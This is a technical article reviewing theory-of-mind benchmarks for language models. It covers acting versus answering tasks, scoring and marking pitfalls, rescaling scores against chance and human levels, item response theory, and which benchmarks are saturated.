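GPT-5, Sonnet, Opus and Gemini did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 succeeded much more often when it had to act. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come from understanding better what characters believe in a finished story. It may be better at planning a series of moves in which no step undoes an earlier one. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. GPT-5 failed the questions on 102 of the false-belief items but completed the acting version of 74 of them, so questions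 alone would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

True-belief and false-belief tasks need separate scores because the two Haiku models did about as well as people on the first kind but almost never created a false belief. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can probably create many true beliefs by putting things where they belong while everyone watches, but to create a false belief it has to control what someone doesn't see.

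The comparison with people depends on the interface. The models worked with text, but people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot, so they dragged characters and objects around a screen instead. The human participants had also passed two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues report that changing the setting affected models more than people. On the false-belief tasks, however, chance could account for the variation between settings, with 88 tasks in each.

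### Sharing a house and a few messages

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the other characters are models too. Teams of two to four work in a simulated home. Each member has private information, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if objects end up in the right places. Afterwards, each member answers questions about what another member knows.

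In one failed task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but spent the first 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. A second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told a third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent sent the right number, the third had no messages left and the task was nearly over.

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. They answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly, but that average is over single attempts, a much easier standard than succeeding three times in a row. The next table gives both measures for both sets of tasks, averaged over the seven models.

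| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, average attempt | 19% | 5% |
| Completed in all three attempts | 6% | 0% |
| Belief questions right, average attempt | 19% | 45% |
| Belief questions right in all three attempts | 6% | 16% |

On the hard tasks, the gap between answering belief questions and acting remains large on either measure. On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The gap on the hard tasks is partly a result of how Juneja and colleagues made them. A language model wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and leading models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The team selected for failure at acting but not on the belief questions, which were easier in the hard set. Judging by the percentages, the results seem to come from about 40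 tasks per set, although the full benchmark has 150 in each.

As a control, the team accepts a task only if models can complete it when everyone has all the private information. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable. The check makes it unlikely that most failures come from getting lost or failing to pick things up. But sharing the information in advance also removes the need to ration messages and decide what to do first, so the check can't separate those skills from theory of mind.

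Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with tracking or sharing knowledge. That count may overstate the role of theory of mind. In eight cases, an agent did its job but didn't tell a teammate who needed to know. Success depends only on the positions and states of objects, so this omission could have caused a failure only if it also led someone to do the wrong thing. *ToMAS* similarly argues that some failures in teams of models generally come from the communication protocol, the tools or the system's design, and involve no belief about a teammate.

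### Why acting is harder, and harder to interpret

A question such as "Where will Sally look?" identifies the person whose belief matters. In a game, the player has to notice that a partner lacks some information, decide whether it matters, and act on it in time. Mistakes also compound, as they do under all-correct scoring. If two players each independently make the right choice half the time, both will be right only a quarter of the time.

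This makes games closer to the way people use models as agents, but a low score could have many causes, some unrelated to the model's reasoning. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked 1,855 of their own games and found that a limit on response length had made some models return empty answers, which their software had silently replaced with moves. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from truncated responses, and the researchers had to withdraw all their results for one model.

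They also found that they had compared the models with the wrong ideal bluffing rate in one game. They had first calculated that a player with a low number should bluff about 34% of the time, but the correct figure for the rules they used was 67%. Changing the prompt's framing also raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's at about 59%. A designer who had tried only one framing could have mistaken the gap between the models for a stable difference.

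Designers can narrow down the causes of a failure by changing one thing at a time. In the word game, they could replace the surgeon with a program that always picks "scalpel", so any failure must be the tailor's. They could then tell the tailor which word the surgeon will choose. If the tailor still picks "fabric", it hasn't followed the rules of the game. If it switches to "scalpel", it had probably failed to predict the surgeon's choice. Designers could also ask the tailor beforehand whether the surgeon knows the tailor's profession, which would show whether the prediction failed because the tailor had lost track of what the surgeon knew.

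## Comparing difficulty across benchmarks

Most teams choose their own models, prompts and scoring rules, so a difference in scores between two benchmarks may reflect how the models were tested as much as the items themselves. Comparing two benchmarks requires at least some models tested on both. Kim and colleagues provide such results in a 2025 study, which tested a prompting method called thought-tracing on four benchmarks and also ran a range of models without it.

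### The same models on four benchmarks

The table shows scores for three of the models without thought-tracing. The FANToM column gives the share of question sets in which a model answered every question correctly. The other columns give average accuracy per question.

| Model | BigToM | ParaphrasedToMi | MMToM-QA | FANToM, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 11.1% |
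| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.8% | 68.3% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| o1, high effort | 98.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 37.9% |

All three models scored highest on BigToM and lowest on FANToM, but the order of the other two benchmarks depends on the model. R1 scored 19 points lower on MMToM-QA than on ParaphrasedToMi, while o1 scored 3.5 points higher. The MMToM-QA scores come from 200 questions, so chance could explain o1's gap but not R1's. A designer who tested only R1 would conclude that MMToM-QA is much harder than ParaphrasedToMi, but o1's scores don't show that difference.

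Kim and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort did not reliably raise scores. From low to high effort, o1 gained five points on ParaphrasedToMi but nothing on BigToM or MMToM-QA. On ParaphrasedToMi's true-belief items, o3-mini's accuracy fell as effort rose but o1's improved, so the results only partly support the paper's claim that accuracy on these items falls with effort. Even at high effort, both models did far worse on true beliefs than on false ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 80.5% on true beliefs and 38.5% on false ones.

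The length of a model's reasoning can be measured without an answer key, but it is not a reliable measure of difficulty across benchmarks. It would work fairly well on ParaphrasedToMi, where the reasoning models wrote more about belief questions than about factual ones, and more when they got a belief question wrong. R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one. On MMToM-QA, it averaged 6.8 before a wrong answer and 6.5 before a right one, although it scored much lower there.

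### Why the raw scores mislead

R1's 49% on MMToM-QA is about chance, since the questions have two options, but it combines 73.5% on belief questions with 24.5% on goal questions. Random guessing would almost never score that low on about 100 questions, so R1 must often have followed a rule that leads to the wrong goal.

Kim and colleagues found a likely explanation in the mistakes models made when using thought-tracing. When a person repeatedly came across an object while searching, the models often concluded that the person was looking for it, although passing it by suggests the opposite. If R1 reasoned the same way, its average score combines fairly good answers about beliefs with a consistent mistake about goals.

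Scores also depend on the choice of items. Kim and colleagues tested models on a cleaned BigToM, without the items on which people disagreed, and on 200 text-only MMToM-QA questions with renamed rooms and objects. Other teams' scores on the published versions may differ for that reason alone.

Changing the prompt can shift a model's score by more than the gap between two benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its FANToM score rose from 11.1% to 40.7%, slightly above o1's. The same kind of prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's BigToM score from 98.0% to 74.3%. The team also gave the reasoning models extra formatting instructions, because these models scored much lower without them. A low score can therefore be partly due to answers in a format the marking program doesn't accept.

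### Rescaling for chance and human performance

A designer can correct for two of these differences, the chance level and the level people reach, with a simple formula:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (human accuracy − chance)

A score of 0% then means no better than guessing, and 100% means as good as people.

For FANToM, guessing almost never gets a whole set right, so chance is about zero. The human figure of 87.5% comes from the 11 student volunteers in the original study. For MMToM-QA, chance is 50%, and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* gives a human accuracy of 82.5%, taken from earlier work. Its table lists only the number, not who was tested or how, so this baseline is harder to judge.

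GPT-4o's two rescaled scores are:

- MMToM-QA: (56.5 − 50) / (82.5 − 50) = 20%
- FANToM: (11.1 − 0) / (87.5 − 0) = 13%

The raw scores were 45 points apart, but the rescaled scores were only seven points apart, so the two benchmarks were about equally hard for GPT-4o without step-by-step prompting.

| Model | MMToM-QA, raw | MMToM-QA, rescaled | FANToM, raw | FANToM, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
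| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 20% | 11.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0% | −3% | 37.9% | 43% |
| o1, high effort | 76.5% | 82% | 37.9% | 43% |

Rescaling also makes the difference between R1 and o1 easier to see. MMToM-QA was harder than FANToM for R1, even though R1's raw score on MMToM-QA was higher, while FANToM was the harder of the two for o1.

The correction magnifies errors in the scores. On MMToM-QA, people score only 32.5 points above chance, so dividing by that gap roughly triples any error in a model's raw score. With 200 questions, o1's raw score has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, which becomes about 18 points after rescaling. Uncertainty about the human score adds further error. If people's true accuracy were 87.5%, o1's rescaled score would be 71% instead of 82%.

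The formula also assumes that a solver who doesn't know the answer picks at random. R1's answers to the goal questions violate that assumption. R1 had learned enough from the stories to answer most belief questions, but its score of −3% on goal questions would suggest that it had learned nothing.

Finally, human accuracy depends on which items the designer keeps. Kim and colleagues kept only the BigToM items with more than 90% agreement, so people are bound to do well on them. If we assume human accuracy is 95%, GPT-4o's rescaled score is (98 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 107%. This would be weak evidence that GPT-4o is better than people at theory of mind, because the team removed items on which people disagreed but not items on which models disagreed.

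These problems also affect averages over many benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model on eight theory-of-mind benchmarks, scored each by its own rule and averaged the scores. Their method averaged 73.1%, compared with 68.7% for a baseline that used as many tokens. FANToM and SimpleToM accounted for 81% of the gain. The Hi-ToM score rose by 4.4 points, and scores on the other five barely changed. Benchmarks where scores can still change a lot have the most influence on such an average.

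### What a score on FANToM can mean

Even scores reported for the same benchmark can use different measures. Published FANToM scores for models from 2025 and 2026 include 40% for one leading model and 90% for another.

The 90% is GPT-5.4's score in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They ran GPT-5.4 for comparison with DITTO, a small model they trained to imitate human behaviour by giving it written criticism during reinforcement learning. They set aside 18 FANToM conversations with 1,086 questions, some multiple choice and some free-answer, about what characters believe, who can answer a question and who has access to a fact. They reported the share of correct answers on a sample of 100 test items per task, so GPT-5.4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

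The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* instead used all-correct scoring. It tested several 2026 models on 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, chosen to preserve the benchmark's mix of contexts and question types. GPT-5.4-nano marked the answers, replacing the original study's text-matching programs. GPT-5.5 got every question right in 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, had scored 12.3% without step-by-step prompting.

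| Model | Tested by | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Sun and colleagues | Individual answers | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | Yi and colleagues | Individual answers | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | The LessWrong post | Completely correct sets | 67.4% |
| o1, high effort | Kim and colleagues | Completely correct sets | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reasoning off | Zheng and colleagues | Completely correct sets | 7.8% |

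The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may be quite consistent. Each set requires about 12 answers, so a model with independent errors would need 97% accuracy per answer to get 67.4% of sets right. Errors on FANToM tend to fall in the same sets, so a somewhat lower accuracy would be enough.

The scoring rule also helps explain why Qwen3.5-35B-A3B appears so weak. Before it was trained to become DITTO, an 8-billion-parameter model got 78.0% of individual answers right. That is ten times Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score, but the smaller model doesn't necessarily understand conversations better.

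The 40.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to reconcile with the rest. In the same experiment, Yi and colleagues gave GPT-4o step-by-step prompts, and it scored 25.9% on the questions about who knows the correct answer. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o step-by-step prompts, it answered every question of this type correctly in 53.7% of the sets. If both figures came from the same answers, the average per question couldn't be far below the share of perfect sets, so the two teams must have used different questions, conversations or marking.

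The scoring of these questions may be flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 scored 26.0% and 26.1%, almost exactly the same as GPT-4o. Three models from different companies are unlikely to be so evenly matched, but a problem with the answer format could give them all about the same score. If so, some of the improvement that Yi and colleagues achieved on FANToM came from fixing the format rather than from better state tracking.

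Their comparison with earlier methods also mixes two measures. They list their own per-question average of 80.0% beside 54.7% for thought-tracing, which is Kim and colleagues' all-correct score. On the same measure, the gap could be much smaller than 25 points, or thought-tracing could even score higher.

GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, 20 points below the students' 87.5%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Faulty items may account for part of it. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and the post calls this reading defensible.

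The errors also seem to have changed since 2023, so a benchmark can stay hard for different reasons over time. Earlier models more often listed people who had missed a fact than left out people who had heard it. Newer models still sometimes list people who missed the fact, but the post describes a fairly persistent tendency to leave people out unless they have explicitly shown that they know it.

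### Putting items on one scale

Rescaling treats a benchmark as a single block. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives every item its own difficulty and every test-taker an ability on the same scale. Land and Bikel used an elaborate version of it to find mislabelled questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, needs only two numbers:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

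When a model's ability θ equals an item's difficulty b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. If researchers could estimate b for every item in BigToM and FANToM on a shared scale, they could compare the two benchmarks directly and identify which FANToM items are easier than the average BigToM item.

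Building such a scale would require several things:

- **Answers to individual items.** Researchers need to know which items each model got right. Most papers publish only averages.
- **Models that took both benchmarks.** Without this overlap, nobody can tell a hard benchmark from one that only weak models have taken. The scale also needs a fixed starting point, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Land and Bikel set the average ability to about 0 and its standard deviation to about 1.
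- **A wide range of models.** An item that every model gets right could be easy or extremely easy. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every text-generating model had given the same answer.
- **Consistent settings.** *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to a planning benchmark, counts each combination of model and test condition as a separate test-taker. For theory of mind, o1 at low and high effort would be two test-takers.

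The Rasch model also has to be adapted to these benchmarks. It assumes that the chance of success approaches zero on very hard items, but random guessing gets half of two-option questions right on average. It also treats answers as independent once ability and difficulty are known, but a language model that misunderstands one FANToM conversation may get a dozen related questions wrong.

A more serious obstacle is that the Rasch model assumes a single ability, θ, so a language model with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. Kim and colleagues' results for ParaphrasedToMi contradict this. The reasoning model QwQ 32B preview scored 27.5% on false beliefs and 90.0% on true beliefs, while o3-mini at high effort scored 99.5% and 28.5%. The more able of the two should have done better on both. Their averages are similar, at 58.8% and 64.0%, even though they fail on opposite kinds of items.

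The planning study likewise found evidence for two distinct abilities, whereas the simplest model assumes only one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes multidimensional versions of the theory, which give each test-taker several abilities. For theory of mind, one dimension might capture whether a model recognises that a character missed something, and another whether it recognises that a character saw it. Comparing benchmarks would then no longer produce a single ranking, since a benchmark could be hard on one dimension and easy on the other.

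*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 41,871 items from 11 other language-model benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. It concluded that many items were saturated and many showed signs of contamination. Item difficulty rarely went above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker with an ability of 3 would have an 88% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1, so even items that difficult would tell researchers little about a language model that strong.

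However, these estimates rest on only 12 models. Zhou and colleagues fitted four numbers for each item, which is a lot to infer from 12 right-or-wrong answers. The estimates stayed similar when they changed the set of items, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, but adding or removing models would be a more relevant test. Land and Bikel used 114 models and left out any whose pattern of right and wrong answers closely matched another's.

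No one appears to have published an item response analysis of a theory-of-mind benchmark. CogToM would be a natural place to start, since it already has answers from 22 models to 8,513 questions. Extending the analysis to FANToM or MMToM-QA would then require running many of the same models on those benchmarks with the same settings and saving every answer.

### Which benchmarks are saturated

The benchmarks have no shared scale, so the best available evidence of saturation is how close strong models come to a perfect score. The table gives recent results for models used without a special theory-of-mind method. These results cannot be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because the models, prompts and measures differ.

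| Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first and second order | GPT-5 | 100% |
| BigToM, cleaned version | o1, high effort | 98.8% |
| ParaphrasedToMi, with factual questions | GPT-5.4 | 88.0% |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% |
| MMToM-QA | Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | 69.4% |
| FANToM, all correct | GPT-5.5 | 67.4% |
| HopToM, fourth order, direct answers | GPT-6 Sol | 32.5% |

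The classic tests are saturated. De Haan and colleagues tested five model settings on three stories at each order of the Sally-Anne test, and the only mistake came from Grok-3-mini on a second-order story. GPT-5 also got full marks on the strange stories test, including the items on sarcasm and double bluff. Claude with reasoning correctly answered every question in the Imposing Memory test, which covers mental states nested up to five deep.

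The cleaned BigToM is saturated too. GPT-4o scores 98.0% and o1 scores 98.8% on 249 items, a difference of two questions, which is too few to separate the models.

On the paraphrased version of ToMi, Kim and colleagues found that the best reasoning model scored 73.0% and the best result with thought-tracing was 77.0%. Yi and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that ToMi, too, is close to saturated, but these scores don't support that. GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 88.0%, in Sun and colleagues' evaluation, but that included questions about where an object is or was at the start, on which models were already near perfect. Its accuracy on the belief questions alone was probably lower.

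Hi-ToM is saturated only for models that use a method built for its kind of story. GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly with the recursive procedure in *Mind the Perspective*, but got 70 out of 100 right in Sun and colleagues' test. Similarly, on MMToM-QA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.4% with step-by-step prompting and 90.9% when Yi and colleagues' program tracked the events, above the human score of 82.5%. Designers can still use both benchmarks to test whether a model can track events unaided.

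FANToM is close to saturated when each answer is scored separately, but not under all-correct scoring. Training can quickly raise scores further. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on other FANToM conversations and nine additional tasks, and it answered 95% of the sampled FANToM questions correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-5.4. A high score from a model trained on the same kind of item doesn't show that the benchmark is easy for models in general.

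Few results are available for models from late 2026. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are far from saturating HopToM when they must answer directly, but how much room for improvement remains depends largely on the reasoning setting.

Models can also average near the maximum while still getting one type of question wrong. With learned rules, Zheng and colleagues' system got both stories right in about 96% of BigToM pairs that asked what a character would believe or do. On backward-belief questions, which require inferring a belief from an action, it got both right in only 37% of the pairs whose answers differed. People relabelling BigToM also agreed least on these questions, so a designer would need to check how many have a clear answer before treating them as the hard part of a saturated benchmark.
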